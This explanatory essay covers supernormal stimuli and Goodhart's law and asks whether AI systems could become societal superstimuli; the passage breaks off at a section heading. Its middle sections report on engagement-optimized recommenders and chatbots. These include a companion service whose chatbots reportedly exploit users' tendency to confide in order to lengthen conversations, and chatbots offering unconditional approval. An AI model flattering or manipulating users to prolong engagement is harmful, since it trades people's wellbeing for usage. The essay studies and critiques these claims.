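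In the bounded example, extreme values of the proxy are useless but not harmful, since the goal only falls back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law, and call the law strong when over-optimizing the measure damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the goal and the measure, especially on how often that gap is very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which concerns AI systems, argues that nobody can predict where the harm will begin if the goal can't be stated mathematically. Human health arguably can't be, so researchers have to measure what happens to people who eat different amounts of sugar to find out how much is too much.

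To avoid extremal failure, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it occurs only in unfamiliar conditions. One way to do this is quantilization, choosing at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. In the bounded example, a random choice from the top 1 per cent would usually have a proxy value a little above 2, where the goal can still be high.

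### The dispute over sugar

In a reply to Garrabrant's post, one reader objected to the sugar example because a taste for sugar had tracked calories well, and ancestral humans needed calories. The reader argued that they would have benefited from Twinkies, an American snack cake, if they had had them. The reader instead blamed an open-ended preference for something that eventually becomes harmful, and suggested brightly coloured fruit as a better example, because the colour once signified vitamins and modern breeding has broken the connection.

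Garrabrant answered that his term "extremal Goodhart" covers the failure of an open-ended preference. The reader still wanted to reserve Goodhart's law for cases like artificial sweeteners, which provide the signal without the benefit. Garrabrant agreed that a change of conditions is not always an instance of the law, but he included sugar because people's pursuit of it had created the conditions in which the proxy failed.

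They disagreed mainly about the goal. The reader treated sweetness as a proxy for calories, so a doughnut is a success and a diet drink is a failure. Garrabrant treated sugar as a proxy for what is good for the eater, so the tenth doughnut is a failure and the diet drink may be harmless or even useful.

An invented benefit curve shows how both descriptions can be correct. Let *s* be the amount of sugar a person eats, in arbitrary units, and let the benefit be

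b(s) = s − s²/200

Suppose that ancestral amounts of sugar ranged from 0 to 50. Within that range, the benefit always increases with sugar, from 0 to 37.5, and is still rising at 50. If every amount in the range is equally common, the correlation between sugar and benefit is above 0.99. As in Staddon's argument about gulls and giant eggs, selection cannot favour people who would stop at 100, because nobody has the chance to eat that much.

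The benefit reaches its maximum of 50 when *s* is 100, so extra sugar helps the first people who get more than their ancestors did, as the reader expected of Twinkies. At 150 the benefit is back to 37.5, at 200 it is 0, and larger amounts do harm. Over the range from 0 to 200, the correlation between sugar and benefit is zero, because the curve is symmetrical about 100. The preference and the effects of sugar are the same, and only the range of available amounts has changed.

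The curve does not account for people getting full. If appetite fades before 100, abundance does no damage, even though selection never acted on the preference at that level. For any real preference, the argument therefore depends on the amount at which the benefit starts to fall and on whether desire weakens before that point. For food, feeding trials and research on the evolution of sweet taste provide some evidence on both.

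### Four different failures

As the dispute over sugar shows, people who agree that a preference has failed may be referring to different events. These include extrapolation of a response, overconsumption, decoupling, and exploitation by a designer with other aims.

A person or animal extrapolates a response when they respond most strongly to something outside the range in which the response developed. Gulls do this when they choose a giant egg, and a person on the benefit curve would do it by wanting 200 units of sugar more than 100. Researchers can demonstrate extrapolation by comparing responses, without measuring harm.

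Overconsumption occurs when a preference for a real good does not keep people from consuming harmful amounts of it. Two hundred units of sugar contain plenty of energy, but their benefit has fallen to 0. The food does not have to be artificial or unusually sweet, since a person can eat too much honey. To show overconsumption, researchers have to measure health or some other outcome at different levels of consumption.

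Decoupling keeps the cue and removes the benefit it used to signal. A diet drink can taste as sweet as a sugary one while containing no sugar. The maker adds sweetness without the sugar that normally causes it, so this seems to be a good human example of causal Goodhart. Garrabrant struggled to find such examples. Decoupling can occur at ordinary intensities, so it is not necessarily a failure at an extreme. It harms a starving person who fills up on diet drinks, but someone who already eats too much may benefit from the missing calories.

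Exploitation requires a designer who gains from the response and whose aims differ from those of the person responding. Suppose a seller's income rises with every unit of sugar sold. Up to 100 units, the buyer and the seller both gain as sales rise. Between 100 and 200, the buyer's benefit falls from 50 to 0 while the seller's income keeps rising. The seller has no reason to stop at 100 unless customers leave, a competitor offers something better or a law prevents further sales. Garrabrant notes that adversarial failure can build on extremal failure, because an adversary can more easily manipulate a few situations with extreme proxy values than all the ordinary ones.

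To show exploitation, a critic has to show what the designer selected for and how it conflicted with the interests of the people who responded. Popularity alone is not evidence of exploitation, because a hospital cook might use the same methods as a snack company to get patients to eat food they need. The designer need not intend harm, or intend anything at all, as the cuckoo shows.

One product can involve several of these failures. A company might adjust the recipe of a sugary drink until people buy as much as possible, which could lead them to drink harmful amounts of real sugar. But people can overeat home-baked cake without anyone exploiting them. The failures also need different remedies. Smaller portions reduce overconsumption but do not restore a missing benefit, and neither smaller portions nor restoring the benefit changes a seller's incentives.

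### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues try to explain all Goodhart-like cases with one theory, which they call proxy failure. A regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the proxy was the number of rat tails, and the agents were the residents. For diet, the regulator is the organism, the goal is nutrition and health, the proxy is the reward from sweet or salty tastes, and the agents are the brain's representations of foods. These representations have no intentions, but they compete for influence over behaviour, and reward strengthens some at the expense of others.

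The theory holds that regulators can seldom do without proxies. They usually cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and they need a common scale for ranking their options. A tongue detects sugar almost at once, while a diet's effects on health may take years to appear. *The sterile society* adds that living systems often lack the energy and computation needed to pursue a complex goal directly.

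John and colleagues propose that a pressure towards failure arises when feedback that has consequences for the agents depends on the proxy, and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not equally serve the goal. Rewarding the proxy encourages actions that both raise it and serve the goal, but it also encourages actions that only raise the proxy, which are often easier. It can even draw effort away from actions that serve the goal without raising the proxy.

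The theory also explains why people might end up where their preferences are least reliable. A proxy can reflect only the finite set of environments in which it developed, while possible future environments are unlimited, so random change would tend to weaken its connection with the goal. But people who pursue a proxy do not explore at random. They look for conditions in which it is high, including some in which the connection fails. This is probably the best argument for Barrett's view, because it explains why modern abundance includes so many sweets and so few bitter greens.

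In an account for the University of Bonn (2023), the researchers stress that this pressure need not make a measure useless. If the goal directly causes the proxy, agents may have no way to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. A proxy can also inflate but remain informative, for example when every animal's signal grows but the fittest still produce the largest.

Competition can also limit proxy failure. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, they may respond by making many short, useless ones. A company that loses enough money this way must change the rule or go bankrupt. Natural selection can correct an animal's preferences in a similar way, but too slowly to keep up with new foods. John and colleagues point to self-control and to legal and social restraints as limits on addiction and other harmful habits.

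John and colleagues also discuss aspartame, an artificial sweetener that binds to the tongue's sweetness receptor and is about 200 times as sweet as sugar. The receptor's response to aspartame doesn't indicate energy, and many people buy the sweetener for that reason. The paper calls this proxy appropriation, in which a failure at one level serves a goal at another, in this case the consumer's. It applies the same term to companies that profit from addictive eating. There too, a product separates a reward from its original function, but it does so to serve the company's goals.

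The theory is still informal. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that complexity makes failure more likely, and that they do not know what a unified mathematical model would look like. The theory is also broad enough to be hard to refute, because a writer can describe almost any disappointing result as proxy failure by choosing a suitable goal. In a commentary on the article, Fernández-Dols (2024) argues that proxies should not be classed as successes or failures, since most goals are too abstract and ambiguous to translate into a single measure. This objection is stronger for a goal such as good education than for adequate energy intake, which researchers can measure.

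### Ainslie's objection

John and colleagues extend their theory to addiction. They treat dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of the brain's proxies for value. Many addictive drugs alter dopamine signals directly, so the brain overvalues the drug and anything associated with it. Other researchers have called this hijacking.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie questions whether this explanation can distinguish addiction from ordinary choice. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), he points out that the brain rewards addictive and adaptive choices in the same way. A strong reward response to a cake cannot show that something has gone wrong, because a ripe peach works through the same system. He also does not think that evolutionary fitness can define people's goals, because people experience their welfare as a pattern of reward. Birth control, for example,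 can improve their lives while reducing the number of children they have.

Ainslie proposes a test based on time. He would say that a reward has hijacked someone's choice only if the person's preference for it is temporary, and he would define a goal as an objective that survives such preferences. Temporary preferences may come from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Suppose a person values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and can have either a reward of 50 on a certain day or one of 100 three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the two are worth about 4.5 and 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On the day itself they are worth 50 and 25, so the person takes the smaller one. The preference reverses two days before the smaller reward is due.

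Another possible cause is a burst of appetite or emotion that people don't anticipate. Someone may sincerely plan to skip dessert and then want it badly when it is on the table. By Ainslie's test, a person who makes this plan every morning and abandons it every evening has a temporary preference, while a person who always wants dessert and accepts its effects does not, even if both eat the same amount.

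Under Ainslie's test, people can be mistaken by their own standards. This avoids the problems of two simpler positions. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addicts' drug use reflects their preferences by definition, which rules out any failure of the kind John and colleagues describe. Judging behaviour by fitness would count a contented, childless life as a failure. Researchers could apply Ainslie's test by asking people to choose in advance and again when the reward is within reach.

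But how long a preference lasts does not always show whether it is good for someone. A person who planned to work all weekend may be better off giving in when a friend invites them for a walk. Many smokers had a stable preference for cigarettes before they knew that smoking caused lung cancer. Comparing their choices over time would not have revealed the harm, which researchers found by comparing the health of smokers and non-smokers.

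## The case that AI will produce supernormal stimuli across a whole society

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued that market competition leads companies to sell supernormal stimuli. By then at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, and he asked how a product could become so absorbing. He thought that makers of games and sweets both win customers by making their products more tempting than their rivals'. Buyers can taste the sugar, salt and fat in a candy bar but not its effect on their health, so companies compete to improve the taste and neglect the health effects.

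Yudkowsky thought the market would only weakly limit how addictive games become. Players who lose their jobs stop paying subscriptions, but a company that made its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers. These figures were guesses, and the number of customers gained depends heavily on how readily they switch. If players divided between two games in proportion to their appeal, a 5 per cent advantage would win 51.2 per cent of the market, taking only about 2.4 per cent of the rival's customers. Competitive pressure is as strong as Yudkowsky supposed only where small differences in appeal decide most choices.

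Some of his readers expected games to become safer, because companies lose paying customers when players die. Another replied that a company could still profit from a game that killed 15 per cent of its players each year, if it drew them away from a game that killed 10 per cent. One reader had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted, and thought that games would lose sales if enough people were like him, but this defence works only for people who recognise their weakness in advance.

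Yudkowsky also doubted that willpower would be enough. He argued that it evolved to deal with ancestral temptations and that resisting stronger ones would use it up faster. Large replication studies have since found little or no evidence that self-control gets used up this way. His argument about competition doesn't depend on that claim, but it does require that many people fail to resist.

### From market competition to AI

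Later writers have made similar arguments about AI. Together, these arguments form a chain of five claims, some about the present and some about the future.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Firms earn money from human responses | Observed |
| AI searches for effective products faster than human designers | Observed for choosing among existing items, forecast for inventing better ones |
| AI adapts products to each person | Observed, but a stronger response than people can produce is a forecast |
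| Each extra item costs little | Observed |
| AI does this for every kind of desire at once | Forecast |

Websites funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer. Lehman (2023) notes in *Machine Love* that recommendation systems commonly select for engagement (continued use of a site or app). Companies can measure engagement easily, but it is harder to tell whether their users are better off.

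*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes A/B testing as an early form of automated search. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that gets the better response. People still usually make the versions. If AI makes them instead, a company can test far more, and the paper expects that this could expose psychological weaknesses that earlier methods missed.

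The appeal of the best version of a product grows much more slowly than the number of versions tested. If the appeal of random versions follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times as much testing therefore raises the best version's distance above the mean by only about half. A search that builds on its earlier successes could do much better, so the forecast depends on AI learning what makes a product appealing.

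Software that adapts to each user is already common. Recommendation feeds differ from user to user, and a chatbot responds to what someone has just written. But a chatbot can respond to a user without having learned how to keep that user talking. It learns this only if its developer uses records of past conversations to train or adjust it to prolong use.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that people already use AI to make stories, songs and pictures because it is cheap and can tailor the results, even where the best human work is better. Low cost could therefore fill a society with AI products that nobody finds unusually attractive. Only the claims about search and adaptation give reason to expect supernormal stimuli, and both are partly forecasts.

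### Lehman's simulated agents

Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher, built a simulation to show how selecting for engagement can make what an agent chooses differ from what is good for it. One agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid. It has the five needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs such as shelter, then safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization (fulfilling one's potential). Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that falls by 1 at every time step. The agent always attends to the lowest unmet need in the hierarchy.

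Some cells satisfy a need. Each of these has a salience (how strongly it attracts the agent) and a replenishment rate (how fast it satisfies the need). The agent remembers the cells it has visited and returns to the most salient one for its current need. It stays until that need is full or a lower need drops to zero.

In Lehman's supportive environment, more salient cells also satisfy needs faster, so the agent's choices serve it well. In the adversarial environment, he added belonging cells that are more salient but replenish the need less. They represent products such as an endless social media feed, which may soothe a lonely person without providing company.

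A cell adds seven times its replenishment rate to the need at each step, while the usual loss of 1 continues. These rules determine how long the agent takes to fill an empty need:

| Replenishment rate | Net gain per step | Steps to fill the need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 133 |
| 1/7 (about 0.14) | 0 | Never |

A full bodily need runs out in 100 steps, so at a replenishment rate of 0.25, which Lehman used in one example, the agent must leave before it has filled an empty need for belonging. Belonging drains again while the agent attends to its lower needs, which leaves less time for esteem and self-actualization. Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs met. Averaged over 40 runs, flourishing was lower in the adversarial environment than in the supportive one. As he reduced the replenishment rate, flourishing fell further and engagement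 rose.

Lehman had designed those attractive cells himself. In a second experiment, he used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to see whether they would emerge without his help. The algorithm kept a population of 30 environments, selected the better half in each generation, and combined and randomly altered those to make new ones. It could change the number of cells for each need, and the salience and replenishment rate of the extra belonging cells, which started out identical to ordinary ones.

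When the algorithm selected for engagement, both engagement and flourishing rose at first. Flourishing then fell as the algorithm settled on environments with many belonging cells that had high salience and very low replenishment. These environments had few cells for self-actualization but plenty for the lower needs, so the agent could quickly return to the belonging cells. When the algorithm selected for flourishing instead, the belonging cells became both attractive and satisfying. Engagement also rose, because the agent spent less time wandering. Agents met an average of 2.38 needs in environments optimized for engagement and 3.40 in those optimized for flourishing.

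Lehman uses these results to criticise revealed preference, the practice in economics and machine learning of treating people's choices as evidence of what they want. His agent kept returning to the slow belonging cells because the algorithm had raised their salience, and it would have returned just as reliably to any other belonging cell made equally salient. An observer relying on revealed preference would wrongly conclude that the agent wanted the slow cells most. Lehman concludes that revealed preferences become incoherent once designers can induce choices, since the choices then reflect the design rather than the chooser's needs.

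The simulation shows that a search for engagement can produce this outcome under certain conditions, but not that those conditions are common. The algorithm could raise salience and lower replenishment independently and without penalty, whereas a real product may have to satisfy people somewhat to attract them. The agent also follows a fixed rule, so it never learns to avoid a cell that satisfies it poorly. Lehman calls the results intuitive given the assumptions. He doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true, and he accepts that researchers have no agreed measure of human flourishing.

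Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the fixed rule matters. Lehman made the belonging cells represent romantic partners and gave the agent a level of self-awareness, which rose after each failed relationship and made unsuitable partners less attractive. The agent eventually preferred a suitable partner. A simulated relationship app that pointed out the pattern sped this up, but agents without the app later reached the same level of flourishing. No algorithm was making the unsuitable partners more attractive, so the experiment does not test whether learning could keep up with a designer who responds to it.

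### Motives and companions

Lehman's attractive cells all served the need for belonging. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) consider how AI might affect five motives they regard as evolved: self-protection, finding a mate, keeping a mate, social status and affiliation (the desire to form and maintain social ties). They review existing research and report no new data. They call a supernormal response "hijacked mismatch".

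Lim and colleagues' best examples concern mating. People in the ancestral environment probably met only a few dozen potential mates in a lifetime, while someone using dating apps and social media can see hundreds or thousands of faces in a short time. AI can add images of attractive people who do not exist. In one study they cite, people who knew that AI had helped to create a dating profile trusted its owner less but found the owner no less attractive. This suggests that knowing AI was involved does not remove the attraction. In another, men who looked at ten photographs of attractive women reported less commitment to their partners. If that effect is real, ordinary photographs can produce it, and AI would only increase the supply.

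The other motives fit the idea less well. People often treat AI with suspicion, as they might a stranger from another group, and in economic games they allocate less money to machines than to humans. In these cases, a human-like machine repels people. AI's threat to jobs and status may be serious, but a worker who fears being replaced is not responding to an exaggerated cue. As for affiliation, readers in one experiment found AI-written political news as credible as news from real organisations, and were more influenced by whether the outlet shared their politics. This shows that AI can imitate real news, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that AI-made misinformation does not so far seem more deceptive than misinformation made by people.

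The review also reports findings that point the other way. After a flirtatious encounter with a virtual character, people in relationships desired their real partners more. Men who described themselves as involuntarily celibate improved their social skills by talking to an AI. The review therefore shows that AI can affect many motives at once, but gives much less reason to think it provides a supernormal stimulus for each.

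In *Irresistible by Design* (2025), Punya Mishra, who studies education and technology, calls generative chatbots perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created. They offer endless patience, close attention and unconditional approval without the friction of a human relationship, where a friend might get tired, disagree or want to talk about something else. Mishra adds that AI companions adapt to each user and that companies profit from keeping users engaged.

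Mishra's evidence comes from an ethics article and press reports about Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The ethics article describes "dishonest anthropomorphism", design that exploits people's tendency to see human qualities in things, and "emulated empathy", the imitation of emotional understanding. It also reports that the company's chatbots appear to use people's tendency to confide in those who confide in them, which makes conversations longer and more intimate. If these reports are accurate, they show a motive and a method for exploitation, but they don't show that people respond more strongly to an AI companion than to a good friend, which would require a direct comparison. Mishra accepts that users differ and that some will benefit.

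### How culture could escape its old limits

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work that people used to do. They define culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and describe it as an evolutionary process in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses.

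Until now, even harmful ideas have needed people to repeat them. A community that adopted a very destructive custom tended to lose out to other communities, and the custom usually disappeared with it. This limit has never been reliable (it did not prevent slavery or religious wars), but it loosely tied a culture's survival to that of the people who practised it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this connection. If AI systems make cultural products, recommend them and eventually consume them, an idea can spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it helps anyone. Their early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out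 similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and it shows only that a pattern can spread between AI systems through human writing.

They also expect AI to speed up cultural change, even if its products are still designed to please people. Societies have slowly learned defences, which Kulveit and colleagues call "cultural antibodies", against spam, online propaganda and addictive games. Faster change would leave less time to develop them. Similarly, an exploiter in nature can change its signals before natural selection can act on its hosts, but here the exploiter would also have to change faster than societies can learn.

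In the more extreme scenario that Kulveit and colleagues forecast, AI-made content and conversation could become superstimuli "far more potent than current social media networks" and make people passive consumers of culture. In the milder scenario, human art and literature flourish but have less influence, and AI companions become common as friends, advisers and therapists. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the milder outcome is obviously bad in itself, but they fear it would leave people less able to correct harmful changes.

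### From private choices to social harm

A preference for AI products could affect people who do not share it. Mishra compares AI with social media, which has changed politics and public life even for people who never opened an account. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect as AI becomes part of more conversation and entertainment, because avoiding it will mean missing more of what other people do together. Someone who replaces their friends with an AI companion also leaves each of those friends with one fewer friend. If this happened often, people who wanted human company would find it harder to get.

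The link to births is more speculative. Yudkowsky ended his essay by citing a novel in which artificial children who are cuter and more fun to raise than real ones lead to humanity's extinction. He called this an argument from fictional evidence. He suggested that birth rates in rich countries might be falling because the market supplies increasingly tempting alternatives to parenthood, while changing nappies remains as unattractive as ever.

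Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, offer a related explanation, in which exaggerated cues lower fertility mainly by making people feel inadequate rather than by offering something more enjoyable than children. They note that most people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable. In their view, crowded cities and constant displays of wealth make people feel that they are losing a competition for status, so they put off having children to study, work and save. They add that dating apps offer so many potential partners that people hesitate to commit.

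AI companions cannot be responsible for the decline in fertility so far, because fertility in much of Europe and in Japan fell below replacement level in the 1970s. They could still lower it further if they reduced the number of couples, and they would not have to be supernormal to do so if people found them easier than dating.

Yong and colleagues also apply adaptation-level theory to pleasure, arguing that frequent intense stimulation makes ordinary pleasures seem dull and creates a desire for something stronger. This would give companies a reason to keep making their products more intense, although each increase would soon lose some of its effect.

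Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence even under autocratic rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce that need while giving companies and states more power over what citizens see and believe. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. A government that regulated harmful AI culture might contain the damage, but it would also gain control over how its citizens understand the world. Most of this argument would hold even if nobody found AI products unusually attractive, because automation alone could make governments less dependent on citizens. Supernormal stimuli would add to the danger by making people less willing or able to resist.

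Such scenarios also depend on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a group of accounts that includes *Gradual Disempowerment*, and finds that all of them assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

### Observations that would count against it

Proponents have proposed measurements more often than tests that could prove them wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content humans make, how common and deep human-AI relationships are, and how well AI systems can influence people's emotions. If human work kept most of its audience and close relationships with AI remained rare as the technology improved, their forecast about culture would look less likely. But they treat the level at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question, so they have no figure that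 would confirm or refute the forecast.

A rise in these measures would not confirm the argument about supernormal stimuli either. AI could produce most of the popular music because it is cheaper, and AI companions could become common among people who have nobody else to talk to. To separate attraction from price and convenience, researchers would have to offer people AI and human alternatives on equal terms and record which they chose. To find evidence of harm, they would also have to follow the people who chose AI.

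Lim and colleagues propose comparing well-being over time and between societies that adopt AI at different rates. Steady or improving well-being where adoption was fastest would count against the prediction of widespread harm. Comparisons between societies would be hard to interpret, because countries that adopt AI quickly tend to be richer and differ in many other ways. Changes within a country as adoption spreads would be better evidence, especially if AI reached some regions or age groups earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their well-being.

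Lehman names studies with human participants as an important next step for his simulation. The most informative study would let people use an engaging but unsatisfying product long enough to become disappointed with it. If most then left for something better, people would differ from his fixed agents in the way that matters most to his result. If they stayed but said they wished they had left, his doubts about revealed preference would apply to them too.

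## The case that the comparison with animals misleads

People constantly warn one another about products, and they can also tax them, ban them or write books against them. Jewel beetles cannot warn one another about beer bottles, and the agents in Lehman's simulation could not tell one another which cells had failed to satisfy them. In a 2010 paper in *Philosophical Psychology*, the Belgian scholars Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing argued that exploiting the biases of a cultural species differs substantially from exploiting those of other animals, and that this limits how far social scientists can use the idea of a superstimulus. They were responding to evolutionary psychologists, who explain human thought and behaviour by the problems human ancestors faced. Some of these psychologists had claimed that people are good at creating superstimuli and that many technologies of pleasure reduce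 their users' reproductive success.

### An old concept in a cultural species

De Block and Du Laing object that most writers on human superstimuli still rely on Lorenz and Tinbergen's early theory. That theory tied the superstimulus to the innate releasing mechanism and the fixed action pattern, a stereotyped sequence of movements that a sign stimulus sets off. Ethologists have since discarded most of these ideas, so a writer who borrows only the concept of the superstimulus names an effect without explaining it.

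Later work on generalization, however, accounts for supernormal responses without Lorenz's mechanism, so the finding does not depend on his explanation. De Block and Du Laing draw on such work. They also restate the evolutionary psychologists' claims in terms of modularity, the view that the mind consists of specialised mechanisms for particular kinds of problem. Modularity is controversial. The National Humanities Center's *The Adaptive Function of Literature and the Other Arts* (2009) calls the strongest version a massive oversimplification that generalizes from the most hard-wired parts of the brain. The dispute matters here because an exaggerated input is fairly easy to define for a mechanism that recognises faces, but much harder to define for a general ability to learn.

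The National Humanities Center's *Does Evolution Explain Our Behaviour?* (2009) argues that evolutionary psychology persuades people through its vocabulary, by describing animals in human terms and humans in animal terms. If a biologist describes a stickleback's "courtship" and a psychologist describes a couple's "mating behaviour", the fish and the couple sound alike before anyone has presented evidence. But some of the evidence, such as peak shift in both pigeons and people, comes from measurements that don't depend on these words.

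Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes humans as completely dependent on culture, which it defines as "stored, transmitted, and constantly edited and updated information". People can therefore inherit defences against supernormal stimuli as well as weaknesses for them. A child may grow up with rules about sweets before meals that no one in the family invented, and a drinker may live in a town where the bars close at eleven.

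The best reply is that makers of tempting products use culture too. Confectioners inherit recipes and improve them, and confectionery wouldn't exist without culture. The ability to learn from others doesn't by itself favour the buyer or the seller.

Self-control is not always a defence either. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, Yudkowsky notes that the players who died must have used some willpower to keep playing without food or sleep. He also asks whether displaying superstimuli in public harms even the people who refuse them, because refusing takes effort. For example, a former gambler might take a longer way home to avoid a casino, and counts of gamblers leave out that effort.

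De Block and Du Laing also concede, in a note, that the most familiar human example may be a poor one. People may overeat sugary and fatty foods because of how the body controls appetite, not because they prefer sweeter or fattier food. If cake is a supernormal stimulus, people should choose it over ripe fruit, whereas if the fault lies in appetite, they might like both equally but go on eating the cake for too long. Either way, overeating would harm them and could be an example of evolutionary mismatch. But the gull's error is choosing the giant egg, so the comparison with gulls supports only the explanation based on preference.

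### Labelling things after they succeed

Barrett says she uses the concept to explain "most areas of modern human woe". In *Curb Your Darwinism*, a review of her book, the historian Marshall Poe lists fashion magazines, pets, crowded cities and even intense intellectual work among her examples. The concept remains popular. Gulf Today's *how to calm down an overstimulated brain* (2026) describes a new book, *Super Stimulated*, in which the Danish biotech researcher Nicklas Brendborg uses it to explain why people struggle to keep to diets or put down their phones.

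Such explanations easily become circular. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a 2015 review, reports that some internet activities are thought to be supernormal because they can deliver unending stimulation. It then says this helps explain why some users get caught in them. This reasoning uses the strong effect to justify the label, then uses the label to explain the effect. It includes no natural object for comparison and no measurement of how strongly people respond to one.

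Writers can also apply the label to nearly opposite features. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* is a 2021 study of the uncanny valley, the unease many people feel at figures that look almost human. It calls make-up and slightly enlarged eyes supernormal because they depart from the typical face and make it more attractive. It also calls averaged faces (blends of many faces) supernormal because they are unusually symmetrical. Psychologists have found that people prefer average-looking dogs, birds and wristwatches too, so a liking for average faces may have little to do with choosing a mate. Some unusual faces attract people and others repel them, so a useful theory has to predict which will attract and which will repel.

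*Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?* (Dubourg and Baumard, 2022) collects research that links popular features of stories with evolved preferences. According to this research, monsters engage a mechanism for detecting predators, and detective stories engage one for foraging and hunting. These links are plausible, but a critic could probably find an equally plausible link for an unpopular genre.

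To make a testable claim, a researcher would have to name the natural object and the relevant feature before seeing the results. The researcher would then measure how much the feature varies in nature and make versions that go beyond that range, keeping novelty, price and convenience equal. If the response is strongest within the natural range rather than beyond it, the claim is wrong.

*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (2020) shows how hard it is to establish that a preference is supernormal. The researchers gave cichlid fish that live in empty snail shells a choice of printed replicas with exaggerated features. The most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated replicas, whose features were three standard deviations above the average. The researchers did not claim to have found a supernormal preference, because real shells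 could be that extreme. They suggested that future tests use even more exaggerated replicas.

Human preferences can fail such a test. For example, people generally find women's bodies most attractive when their waist-to-hip ratio is within the usual range for women of childbearing age, about 0.70 to 0.80. Researchers could test how often a chatbot agrees with its user in the same way. They could record how often close friends agree with each other, then give people versions of the same chatbot that agree less often, equally often and more often. If people most liked the version that agreed about as often as a friend, the chatbot's agreement would not be supernormal, however popular the chatbot was.

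A questionnaire cannot replace this kind of comparison. *Measuring Preference for Supernormal Over Natural Rewards* (Goodwin, Browne and Rockloff, 2015) sets out to measure the strength of that preference, and mentions snack foods, alcohol and pornography as products that appear to have supernormal features. A scale like this can show that some people are more drawn to such products than other people are. But somebody has to decide beforehand which products are supernormal, and the answers can't show whether that decision was right.

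Defenders can reply that careless use doesn't make a concept false. A researcher can still test whether a product is supernormal, even if its popularity suggested the idea. Barrett also means the concept as a practical warning, which may help people without being a proven explanation. But the warning becomes less useful as the list grows, because people learn little about what to avoid from a list that includes snacks, kittens and difficult problems.

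### What is known about the past

Barrett (2010) repeats evolutionary psychologists' claim that "our modern skulls house a stone age mind". Poe objects that nobody has observed the environment in which that mind evolved. Biologists can watch bacteria become resistant in hospitals that use antibiotics, so they can observe the trait and the conditions that favoured it, but for a human instinct they usually have only the trait. Poe thinks evolutionary explanations of particular instincts make sense but remain hypotheses, and he agrees with Barrett that some instincts conflict with modern life.

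The philosopher David Buller and the biologist Marlene Zuk raised broader doubts. In a 2005 book, Buller argued that researchers know too little about ancestral social life to work out which specialised abilities it would have favoured. In a 2013 book, Zuk argued that humans were never perfectly suited to their surroundings, and that evolution can be fast. In several populations, most adults can digest milk, an ability that spread after people began to keep livestock. In her own research, Zuk found that most male crickets on the Hawaiian island of Kauai stopped singing within about 20 generations, after the arrival of a parasitic fly that finds crickets by their song.

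A supposed preference for savannah landscapes illustrates the problem. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016) reports that children who had never visited a tropical savannah chose it from photographs of various environments as the best place to live in or visit. They could have an evolved preference for places that were once safe, or they could have had pleasant experiences of parks, which also have open grass and scattered trees. Adults in the same research liked familiar landscapes about as much as savannah, so experience has some influence.

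Other researchers question how much of the mind people inherited genetically from the Stone Age, and how much is common to all people. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues that cultural evolution, not genetic evolution, shaped imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds. If she is right, some of the abilities people use to talk to a chatbot may have changed considerably since the Stone Age. Henrich and colleagues question whether findings from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies apply to the whole species. A response that researchers have found only in such societies may be a local habit.

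Much of the case for supernormal stimuli requires very little knowledge of the past. A biologist can say that aspartame or an endless video feed lies outside ancestral conditions simply because no ancestral population had it. But new products aren't necessarily irresistible, and most fail. Uncertainty about the past matters more when a writer claims to know what a preference was for, or at what point it should stop being useful.

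The objection is therefore stronger for some preferences than for others. Sugar clearly has nutritional value, and many animals that never lived on a savannah also like it. But nobody knows how much praise people received 100,000 years ago. Some may have been flattered for much of their lives, and people may have evolved a distrust of flattery as well as a taste for it.

### Whose goal has failed

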